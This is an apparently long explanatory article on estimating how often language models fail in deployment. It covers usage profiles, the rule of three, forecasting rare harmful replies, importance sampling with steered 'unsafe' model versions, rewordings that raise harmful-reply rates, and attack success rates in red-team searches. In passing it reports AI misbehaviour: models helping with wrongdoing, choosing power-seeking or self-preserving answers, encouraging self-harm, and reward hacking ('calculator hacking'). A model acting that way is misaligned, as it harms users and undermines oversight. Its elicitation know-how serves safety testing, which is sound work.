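For an assessor who expects a success rate between 80% and 90%, the paper suggests *a* from 8 to 18 and *b* from 2 to 4, but some combinations of these values give a mean outside the expected range. The mean of μ is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so *a* = 8 with *b* = 4 gives 67%.

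HIP-LLM can also estimate the probability that the next *n* tasks will all succeed. For a model known to succeed 85% of the time, the probability of ten successes in a row is 0.85¹⁰, or 20%. If the assessor instead thinks that success rates of 75% and 95% are equally likely, the average is still 85%, but the probability of ten in a row is 33%.

### The test with assumed profiles

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no usage data, so they made each benchmark's share of use proportional to its number of questions, which gave coding 15% and reasoning 85%. They then varied the mix of the two reasoning sets, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages) and RACE-H (multiple-choice questions from school reading exams), which also appear in Zhao's example. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. With 80% BoolQ and 20% RACE-H, GPT-4o's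 expected reasoning score is 0.8 × 90.9 + 0.2 × 55.2 = 83.8%.

| Mix | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% BoolQ, 20% RACE-H | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| 20% BoolQ, 80% RACE-H | 62.3% | 85.2% |

The mix matters a great deal for GPT-4o and little for Sonnet. The arithmetic is correct, but GPT-4o's score of 55.2% on RACE-H is doubtful. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, scored 82.0% on the same set, and GPT-4o ranks second of the four models on that set elsewhere in the paper. A scoring error might explain the low figure, in which case GPT-4o would be much less sensitive to the mix.

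The researchers also simulated a system with a true success rate of 58.6%. With 1,900 tests, HIP-LLM's estimates were off by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points when the shares came from the number of tests and by 0.4 to 1.2 points with the true shares, so knowing the true shares helped a little. The results for ten times as many tests are hard to use because two of the reported ranges for the median lie entirely below their 90% intervals, which is impossible.

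### Intervals for the shares

HIP-LLM's intervals reflect uncertainty about prior beliefs. The method allows uncertain shares in principle, but its theorems assume they are fixed, so an interval can be narrow even if nobody knows how people use the model. Zhao suggests using a set or range of plausible profiles when precise frequencies can't be justified.

If between 50% and 70% of a user's questions resemble BoolQ and the rest resemble RACE-H, GPT-4o's score will be between 73.1% and 80.2%, and Sonnet's between 87.0% and 88.2%. With more than two categories, the tester first gives each one its minimum share. To find the highest possible overall failure rate, the tester then assigns the remaining use to the categories with the highest failure rates first, up to their maximum shares. Starting with the lowest failure rates instead gives the lowest possible overall rate.

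In the first example, suppose writing is 40% to 60% of use, looking things up 35% to 50%, and health questions 2% to 10%. The failure rate is then between 1.8% and 3.4%. Nearly all of this range comes from uncertainty about the share of health questions. If the tester knew that share was 5%, the range would shrink to between 2.3% and 2.45%, even with the other two shares as uncertain as before. A tester with a small budget should therefore spend it on measuring the shares of the categories where the model fails most.

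### Objections to categories

A tester could sort the same requests by occupation, hazard or subject, and none of these is the single correct choice. Every way of dividing the requests gives the same expected failure rate if the shares are correct and the tests in each category are a random sample of what users ask. Lists seldom meet the second condition, because experts or benchmark makers wrote the tests, so the choice of categories can change the estimate. In HIP-LLM the grouping also affects the estimate directly, since it determines which subdomains' results influence each other's estimates.

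More seriously, failures may be concentrated in a small part of a category. If a model fails on one particular 5% of an occupation's tasks, 30 random tests will miss the problem 21% of the time, and five tests will miss it 77% of the time. The best response is to divide a category further wherever failures cluster, but the amount of testing grows quickly. Wang and colleagues count 5,806 tasks in O\*NET that involve a computer. Testing each one 30 times would take about 174,000 tests, and in GDPval an expert needed more than an hour to grade one comparison.

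Lists also have no category for uses that nobody foresaw. Even among existing benchmark tasks, 8% matched no O\*NET domain. A tester can add an "other" category, but if its failure rate is unknown, the overall failure rate is uncertain by that category's full share of use, as with new uses in a log. Estimating that share also requires logs, or something like them. However, a list can include work that people have not yet given to AI, which no log contains. Patwardhan and colleagues wanted GDPval to cover such work for this reason.

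### A separate rate for each group

Zhao argues that testers should state reliability for a specified group of users, because one average may describe nobody's experience. For example, Seshadri and colleagues had groups of users, most with about 40 people, attempt the retail cases with the same agent. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the cases. Differences between young participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and could be due to chance.

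If nine in ten of a shop's customers belonged to the first group and the rest to the second, the overall failure rate would be 50.5%, close to the first group's 49.4% but well below the second group's 60.6%. Since the researchers assigned the cases at random, differences in what people wanted done can't explain the gap. A task list would not have revealed it, even with the exact share of each task. Simulated users would also have been a poor substitute for people, because success rates with the two differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

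Separate rates require far more data. With ten groups and 20 categories, running 1,000 tests for each combination requires 200,000 tests. Zhao suggests that estimates for small groups could use evidence from larger ones, as HIP-LLM does for subdomains, but this can hide the differences that the separate rates are meant to show. Suppose an agent succeeds in 16 of 40 tests (40%) with a small group, and the mean for all groups is 50% and has the weight of 100 tests. The group's estimate becomes about 47%, which reduces its gap from the mean from 10 percentage points to about 3. Zhao accepts that for some groups the data may support only a cautious bound, or no claim at all.

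## What can a sample say about failures too rare to appear in it?

Suppose a tester has a correct input distribution, draws 100,000 independent conversations from it and finds no serious failures. The failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the probability that *n* conversations contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, the tester finds the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

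(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If a random sample of 100,000 conversations contains no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 per 100,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6 per 100,000. Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that no trial participant had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

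The rule covers only failures that the tester would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before they interpret a count of zero. If a grader catches half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6 per 100,000. Dependence between replies also raises the bound. If 100,000 replies are only as informative as 5,000 independent ones, it is 60 per 100,000. Like any estimate from past traffic, the bound doesn't cover new uses.

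### Failures that appear only at scale

A widely used assistant has far more conversations than anyone can test. Consider a failure that occurs in one conversation in 10 million.

| Conversations | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 10% | 0.1 |
| 30 million | 95% | 3 |
| 1 billion | nearly 100% | 100 |

Williams and colleagues use a failure this rare as an example of what deployment simulation is likely to miss. A simulation of a million conversations would probably contain no example, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 3 per million, or 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. To show that the rate is below one in 10 million, the tester would need about 30 million conversations without a failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody saw during development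 is likely to become prominent in deployment because people use these models so much.

### The detection threshold in the GPT-5.4 study

The rule of three applies to a kind of failure that the tester already knows how to recognise. Williams and colleagues also wanted to rule out new kinds of misalignment in GPT-5.4's real conversations, which is harder because an auditor may overlook a single strange reply. They assumed that their audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were no more than ten new kinds. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. The detectable-incidence threshold θ is then the frequency at which

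Pr[Binomial(*N*, θ) < 10] = 0.05/10 = 0.005

With a sample of about 700,000, θ is 0.00286%, or one reply in 35,000. A kind of misbehaviour this common would appear 20 times per sample on average, and fewer than ten times in only 0.5% of samples. The audit found nothing new, so under these assumptions GPT-5.4 had no new kind of misalignment at or above that frequency.

The threshold is nearly seven times the rule-of-three bound for the same sample, because it requires ten occurrences and allows for ten kinds of failure. A kind of failure just below the threshold would occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies.

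The assumption about the audit is the weakest part of the argument. The main evidence for it is that the audit would have found calculator hacking, which was common. If the audit reliably detected only kinds of failure that appeared at least 100 times, the threshold would be about 0.018%, more than six times as high.

### Rare inputs and rare replies

A failure rate of one in 10 million could mean that one input in 10 million makes the model fail every time, or that every input makes it fail once in 10 million replies. Most real failures are probably somewhere in between. The distinction matters because a tester can sample as many replies to one input as the budget allows, but this won't reveal a failure caused by an input that isn't in the test set.

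The elicitation probability, *F*(*x*) in the formula for the failure rate, is the probability that one fixed query produces a given behaviour when the model's reply is sampled at random. A single reply only shows whether the model failed that time, so a query with an elicitation probability of 1% usually looks the same as one with a probability of one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured these probabilities for a small set of queries and used the largest ones to forecast what would happen with many more queries.

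### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

The method starts by converting each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *F*(*x*))

A higher probability gives a higher score. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that for high scores the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* by ordinary least squares to the ten highest scores in the test set. To find the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for ψ, then convert the result back into a probability *Q*(*n*):

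ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

*Q*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*)))

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent values tends towards one of three distributions. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with how language models improve with more training, so the assumption is plausible but unproven for elicitation probabilities.

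In an invented example, a tester measures 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. For simplicity, the line here passes through these two points instead of being fitted to ten points.

| Queries *n* | *Q*(*n*) as a power of ten | *Q*(*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
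| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |

Each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third. A tester who sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failure, yet the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce a failure about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues forecast three measures of risk from *m* test queries:

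| Measure | Meaning | How they forecast it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among *n* queries | *Q*(*n*) |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries with an elicitation probability above a limit τ | 1/*n*′, where *Q*(*n*′) = τ |
| Aggregate risk | The probability of at least one failure when the model replies once to each of *n* queries: 1 − Π(1 − *F*(*xᵢ*)) | Simulated queries, with the fitted line supplying the top 1/*m* and the test results the rest |

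Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, all meant to elicit dangerous chemical or biological information. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular answer, or of a key word in it, because they could calculate this without sampling thousands of replies. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, and used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000.

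They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Average error, fitted tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

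The fitted tail predicted the true worst-query risk to within a factor of ten in 72% of forecasts. It underestimated the risk in 34% of all forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the fitted tail tends to overestimate risk, which is the better error for a safety test.

But an average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than three powers of ten on average. A company could use such forecasts to decide which risks need more testing, but it could hardly use them to show that a risk is below a precise limit.

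The method did better in some other tests. Jones and colleagues sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether any query would have more than a 50% chance of eliciting the word. The researchers also tested whether any system instructions for ordinary business and medical assistants would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error in the worst-case probability was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. When no test instruction had yet produced a probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average error was 14 points for the method and 18 for the baseline.

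### The assumption of a shared distribution

These forecasts combine rare inputs with rare replies, and they assume that the test queries and the queries in use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same generated queries, so their results show how well the method handles a change in the number of queries but not in their kind. They suggest that developers could draw test queries from past use or a small beta test, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model.

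The effect of a wrong distribution depends on how it is wrong. Suppose every kind of dangerous query in the invented example is ten times as common in use as in the test set. Then 10,000 real queries are as risky as 100,000 test queries, and the worst-query risk is 1 in 60 instead of 1 in 460. The forecast is too low by a factor of about eight, which is no worse than the method's usual error.

A kind of query that the test set lacks can do much more damage. If one real query in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time, the worst of 10,000 queries will probably have an elicitation probability of about 50%. The line does not reflect this, because it was fitted to queries that fail for other reasons. Even a test set of 1,000 queries from the correct distribution would contain no query that uses the trick about 90% of the time. The method therefore also needs the most dangerous queries to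 be extreme versions of those in the test set.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make the line more reliable by changing the model. The method randomly splits the training tasks into a small set and a large one, fits the line to the small set, and trains the model to reduce the line's errors on the large set. Training adjusts a task's risk score only to lower it, to avoid making failures predictable by making them worse. Because the split is random, both sets have the same distribution, so the procedure does not prepare the forecast for a change in how the model is used.

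### Estimating rare replies to one query

Measuring a small elicitation probability by plain sampling takes many samples, which is why Jones and colleagues relied so much on particular answers and key words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful reply to a fixed query. Because the query is fixed, the rarity comes entirely from which reply is sampled.

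They first showed that testing only one reply per request can miss many failures. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models with public weights, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them. The figures for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, were 0.3% and 17.9%.

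An automatic judge decided which replies were harmful. If it flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even if every reply were harmless. Olmo's figure was only 17.9%, so the judge was probably more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's replies, but some of the rarest failures may still be the judge's errors.

To reduce the number of samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, with replies in place of cut-ins. The procedure has three steps:

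1. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. To keep its replies close to the original's, they can blend the two models' word probabilities or let the original finish a reply that the unsafe version started.
2. They try many settings on a tenth of the requests and choose the one that should give the least variable estimates.
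3. They sample replies from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how probable it is under the original model relative to the unsafe version.

Anyone with the model's weights can calculate the probability of a reply exactly, whereas the frequency of a cut-in has to be estimated from recordings.

The estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. With 500 replies, the method can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 plain samples would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time. It also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, where it reduced the number of replies needed most when the behaviour was rarest.

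Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples, but only for requests where those samples contained at least one harmful reply. The check therefore couldn't confirm the method's much smaller estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion. Such an estimate could be far too low if the unsafe version rarely produces the kind of harmful reply that the original would give.

An error in the input distribution doesn't affect an elicitation probability, because the query is fixed, but it does affect an estimate of the failure rate in real use. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful replies. For one request about spreading prejudice, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the most effective rewording. Picking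 the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences, but plain sampling confirmed the pattern. With 100 replies per request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of a subset of the original requests, and to 61% when each was replaced by its most effective rewording.

If 1% of the people making that request used the effective rewording and the rest used the original, the failure rate would be 0.28%, nearly all of it from the 1%. A tester who believed that only 0.1% used the rewording would get an estimate ten times too low, however precisely they had measured both probabilities.

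Angell and colleagues also used the estimates to predict the worst case among new queries. They put 30% of the 7,725 rewordings in a test set and predicted the probability that at least one of *n* queries from the other 70% would exceed a given risk. The predictions were accurate, but the random split put rewordings of nearly every request in both sets, so the new queries were new wordings of requests already tested. Predicting the worst case among untested requests is much harder.

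### Estimating rare inputs

The opposite case is a model that always gives the same reply to the same input, so that only the input is random. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this with very small models of one, two and four layers. They defined eight input distributions in which each token is independent of the others, such as random hexadecimal strings and random English words weighted by their frequency. They then estimated the probability that the model would choose a particular token next.

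They selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, according to about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost never have seen the event. They compared four methods:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling calculates which input tokens push the model towards the target and makes those tokens more common at each position.
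- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling changes one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs that favour the target, so it can also find combinations of tokens that work together.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits the model's final activations into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.
- Gaussian Logit Difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then reads the probability from its tail.

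Both importance-sampling methods outperformed the decomposition, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability every time. But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event, which can be impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the output as random would still give the probability of that output. Wu and Hilton therefore remained interested in methods that use the model's activations.

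The ranking also depended on a correction that a tester could not make in practice. Because many raw estimates were zero, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the methods without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while the decomposition gave estimates that were systematically too high.

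Parulekar and Liu proposed another method that replaces one rare event with a chain of more common ones. For example, nine successive steps with a 10% probability each have a combined probability of one in a billion. The method searches for activations that favour the target more and more strongly. Its estimates were less biased than the decomposition's but more scattered. It usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, while the decomposition did better when underestimates counted much more. Parulekar and Liu caution that some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any real text, and that the results are not a safety certificate. Even the reference probabilities are uncertain, because a one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

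An error in the assumed input distribution causes an error in these estimates. If the event requires three particular tokens, and each is twice as common in use as the tester assumed, the true probability is eight times the estimate. Tokens in real text also depend on one another, and importance sampling requires the tester to be able to calculate the probability of every sampled input. Wu and Hilton suggest that another generative model could supply the distribution, but the estimate would then apply to that model's text rather than to what users write.

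A tester can allow for some error without knowing the true distribution. Let *D*(*x*) be the probability of an input in the test distribution and *P*(*x*) its probability in use. If no input is more than *C* times as common in use as in the test distribution, then

Σ *P*(*x*) · *F*(*x*) ≤ *C* · Σ *D*(*x*) · *F*(*x*)

If *C* is 1,000, a failure rate below one in a billion on the test distribution guarantees a rate below one in a million in use. This is one reason to estimate probabilities that seem too small to matter. Wu and Hilton propose applying their methods to a distribution wide enough to include every input a model might receive, to find out whether the model would ever do something catastrophic.

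For free text, however, *C* can be enormous. If the test distribution draws each word at random from 1,000 equally likely ones, a particular 20-word message has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. If one real message in a billion is that message, *C* is at least 10⁵¹. The tester would have to show that the failure rate on random text is below 10⁻⁵⁷ to guarantee a rate below one in a million in use, but tests of these methods covered only rates down to 10⁻⁹.

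## What does a search for failures show when there is no input distribution?

Many tests of language models do not assume an input distribution. A tester, or a program that writes prompts, tries whatever seems likely to make the model fail, then tries more prompts like the ones that caused failures. This can find failures quickly, but it does not show how often users will encounter them.

### From failures found to failures in use

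Suppose a tester suspects that an assistant gives unsafe advice about combining two particular medicines. The tester writes 1,000 questions on the subject, and the assistant fails on 300. If 1% of all requests are of this kind, the assistant fails this way on 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.3%, of all requests. If one request in 10 million is of this kind, it fails this way on 3 requests in 100 million. The last column applies these rates to 2.6 billion messages a day, aivancity's figure for ChatGPT in June 2025.

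| Share of requests of this kind | Failures as a share of all use | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 7.8 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 78,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 3 in 100 million | 78 |

The search result is the same in every row, so the tester has to get the share from somewhere else, such as usage logs.

The calculation also assumes that the 1,000 questions resemble the ones people ask about these medicines. Someone looking for failures tends to write difficult questions. If the assistant fails on only 3% of real questions, every figure in the table is ten times too high. The figures could also be too low, for example if real users forget to mention a kidney disease that the tester always included. A tester who knows that the share is 1%, but not how the test questions relate to real ones, can say only that these failures affect at most 1% of use.

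Zhao accepts that tests chosen to cause failures can contribute to a reliability estimate, provided the tester can justify the probability of selecting each test and the tests cover all the demands included in the reliability claim. Someone who writes prompts by intuition can't state those probabilities. A program could record them, but if it learns from each attempt, its proposal distribution keeps changing. Even with good records, a few tests may carry nearly all the weight in the estimate, so Zhao recommends checking for extreme weights.

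### What a search can establish

One confirmed failure disproves the claim that a model never fails in that way. The tester needs to record the complete input, the model version and its settings, and to check that the reply was a failure. A later harmless reply to the same input doesn't refute the finding, because replies vary at random.

For a single prompt, a search can put a lower bound on the probability of failure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats all possible replies as a tree that branches at every token. The probabilities of the harmful replies found so far add up to a lower bound, however the search chose its branches. If it finds three harmful replies with probabilities of 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.05%, the model fails on this prompt at least 0.35% of the time. One could do the same across inputs by adding up *P*(*x*) · *F*(*x*) for every failing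 input found, but *P*(*x*) is undefined without an input distribution.

Testers can also show that a repair worked on a particular input. If the old version failed in 30% of its replies to that input, 20 clean replies from the new version are good evidence of a change, since an unchanged model would produce them less than 0.1% of the time. If the old version failed in 1% of replies, testers need about 300 clean replies to reach even the usual 5% significance threshold.

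But the repair may not extend to similar inputs. GPT-5.4, for example, passed all of OpenAI's hard prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, yet it still helped with such wrongdoing in use. The tester should therefore withhold some failing inputs from the people making the repair, and search again afterwards.

A search can also compare two models, if both face the same prompts, number of tries and judge. The result still depends on which requests the search favours, as in this invented case:

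| Kind of request | Share of the search | Share of use | Model A fails on | Model B fails on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 90% | 1% | 40% | 10% |
| Everything else | 10% | 99% | 1% | 5% |

In use, model A fails on 1.4% of requests and model B on about 5%, but the search makes B seem much safer, because A fails on 36% of the search prompts and B on 9.5%. The comparison is also unfair if someone developed the search against only one of the models, because the prompts will then target that model's weaknesses.

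When a search finds no failures, the result applies only to that search and its budget. If the search made 1,000 tries, all independent draws from one proposal distribution, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate for prompts from that distribution. The bound doesn't cover users' prompts, which come from a different distribution.

Jones and colleagues' forecasting method can extend such a result to a larger search of the same kind. When they used 900 test queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. A developer could therefore estimate whether somebody who tried a hundred times as many queries would find a failure, as long as they wrote the queries in the same way and did not adapt them to the model's replies.

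It also matters whether the search could have found the failure. To check this, a tester could train a copy of the model to fail in ten known ways and run the search on that copy. Finding no failures in the real model is some evidence that it has none if the search found nine of the ten in the copy, but very little evidence if it found only two.

### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that a judge counts as successful. Its formula is that of the failure rate, with the proposal distribution *q*(*x*) in place of *P*(*x*):

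attack success rate = Σ *q*(*x*) · *F*(*x*)

An attack success rate depends on both the model and how the tester chooses prompts. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, 2025) reports a 100% success rate on a benchmark of harmful requests and an 85% rate of invented facts. The programs that wrote the prompts had been trained to produce these results, so the 85% figure does not measure how often the models invent facts in ordinary conversations.

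Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine when two such rates can be compared. They treat each rate as an estimate of a quantity that testers must define in advance by stating what counts as success, which distribution of harmful goals they are sampling from, and what resources and information the attacker has. Two studies that differ on any of these may be estimating different quantities. They compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one.

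Such mismatches often arise because studies allow different numbers of attempts. If an attempt succeeds 2% of the time, 50 independent attempts will include at least one success 64% of the time. For the same model and prompts, a study that allows one attempt might therefore report 2%, and a study that allows 50 might report 64%.

The average failure rate for a single try isn't enough to calculate the rate over many tries. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on each of 100 prompts. The average rate for a single try is 10%, but with 50 tries per prompt, nearly every prompt will produce at least one failure. If the model instead always fails on ten of the prompts and never on the other 90, the rate is 10% for a single try and still 10% after 50. Chouldechova and colleagues found a difference of this kind when they varied a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its replies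 are. The average rate for a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the failure probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied.

The judge can also measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that most studies of this kind define safety as refusing harmful requests. A reply that doesn't refuse may then count as a successful attack even if it contains nothing useful to a criminal.

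### Why counting faults misleads

A search often produces a list of distinct failures, but a longer list does not necessarily mean a less reliable model, because some faults rarely cause failures. Many of the faults in Adams's IBM data would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Customers presumably found these faults only because so many ran the same software. On 10,000 installations, a fault this rare would cause about two failures a year.

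Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from fixing a relatively small number of frequent faults, which users found early in a product's life. Repairs could also introduce new faults. Removing a fault that causes one failure every 5,000 years, on average, saves one user 0.0002 failures a year. If one repair in 1,000 introduced a fault that caused a failure every year, the average repair would add 0.001 failures a year, five times as many as it prevented.

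Failure searches are especially likely to produce long lists of rare faults, because they find what is easy to search for, whether or not users would encounter it. It is also unclear how to count a language model's faults. A programmer can count the corrections made to a program's code, but 300 wrong answers about medicines could come from one fault in the model or many.

### Likelihood under a language model

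If nobody knows how often users write a given prompt, a tester could use the probability that a language model assigns to it as a measure of how natural it is, and search for failures on the more natural prompts. Adaptive stress testing similarly searches for crashes that involve ordinary driving, using a driving model based on recorded traffic. A language model's probabilities are a less reliable guide to actual use, because the model is trained mainly on published text, and people do not publish text in the proportions in which they ask an assistant for things.

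Another problem is that longer prompts tend to have lower probabilities, even when they are just as natural. If each token has a probability of about one in ten given the text before it, a 10-token question has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and a 100-token question 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The tester can compare average probabilities per token instead, but that average is not the probability of a prompt, so the tester can't calculate a failure rate from it.

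Transluce's propensity bound, from June 2025, uses likelihood differently, to measure how readily a model gives a certain kind of reply. According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the organisation on a mathematics education website, it is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's replies meet a criterion written in plain language. The bound guides programs trained with reinforcement learning as they search for realistic prompts.

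The search needs this guidance because ordinary samples of replies would usually contain no example of the behaviour, and so would not show which of two prompts is better.

A bound of this type can be derived with importance sampling. Let *M*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, and let *J*(*y*) be a judge's score between 0 and 1 for how fully the reply meets the criterion. The aim is to bound the average score, *A*(*x*). The tester draws replies from another distribution *q*(*y* | *x*) that shows the behaviour often, for instance the same model with instructions to behave that way. Because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms,

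ln *A*(*x*) ≥ average of [ln *J*(*y*) + ln *M*(*y* | *x*) − ln *q*(*y* | *x*)], for replies *y* drawn from *q*

If every reply from *q* gets the full score of 1 and is 1,000 times less probable under the original model than under *q*, the bound is one in 1,000. A better prompt raises the bound even if no ordinary sample has contained the behaviour, so the program can learn from the bound.

Transluce used the method on models with public weights from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and found previously unknown behaviours, including models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. This is worrying because a user could plausibly write such a prompt by accident. A high bound shows that the model often misbehaves on a prompt, but not how many people will write that prompt. A low bound isn't reassuring, because *q* may have missed the kind of bad reply the model tends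 to give.

Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann similarly argues in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that testers also need to know how likely the contexts are in real use. Schwettmann suggests measuring behaviour on user data where testers have it, and mentions realistic user simulators that Transluce is building to compare models.

### A distribution made from a language model

A tester can also use a language model to define a complete distribution over prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a small model's vocabulary to turn 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt. They send the prompt to the model under test and measure, for example, whether the reply reaches 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing time. If such replies are rare, they repeatedly keep the prompts that produced the longest tenth of replies and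 generate variations on them. They then multiply the probabilities of the successive steps to estimate how likely such a reply is.

This gives a proper probability, which agreed with plain sampling in four test cases. But the probability depends heavily on which model supplies the vocabulary. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated chance of such a long reply was 54.5% when it supplied its own vocabulary and 0.93% when a small Qwen model did.

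Using one vocabulary for all models makes comparisons fairer, but the size of a difference can still depend on which small Qwen model is used. A newer Nemotron was about 1.2 times as likely as Qwen3.8-27B to get stuck repeating itself with one small Qwen model, and 7 times as likely with another.

Eshra and colleagues describe their results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The prompts are strings of tokens that no user would be likely to write, and in tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them. The method is useful for comparing models on strange inputs, but a company that reported the 54.5% as a failure rate would badly mislead its customers.

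### Coverage and diversity

Some testers try to cover as many kinds of input as possible instead of estimating how often each occurs. They may set a target, such as ten tests for every combination of topic and language, or reward a search for finding prompts unlike its earlier ones. Li trains prompt-writing programs in rounds, with each round designed to find prompts that earlier rounds missed. This helps keep the search from returning the same type of failure repeatedly, a problem that adaptive stress testing also had.

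Like an estimate from a task list, a coverage target assumes that the model behaves similarly throughout each category. Diversity scores have the further weakness of comparing prompts with one another rather than with what people write, so a search can find 50 very different ways to make a model fail without finding one that a user would try.

Coverage can still help a tester decide when to stop. If 60 of 300 failures are each the only example of their kind, the Good–Turing method used earlier for logs suggests that about 20% of further failures from the same search will be of new kinds. This estimate requires independent draws from an unchanging proposal distribution, so it doesn't suit a search that adapts to its earlier results. It also applies only to the failures this search would find, which may be quite different from those users will encounter.

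### The worst case over a stated set

A tester who makes a claim about every input in a set doesn't need to know how often each input occurs. If an assistant accepts only 500 commands, the tester can try them all. If replies vary at random, the tester has to try each command many times, but still doesn't need to know which commands are popular.

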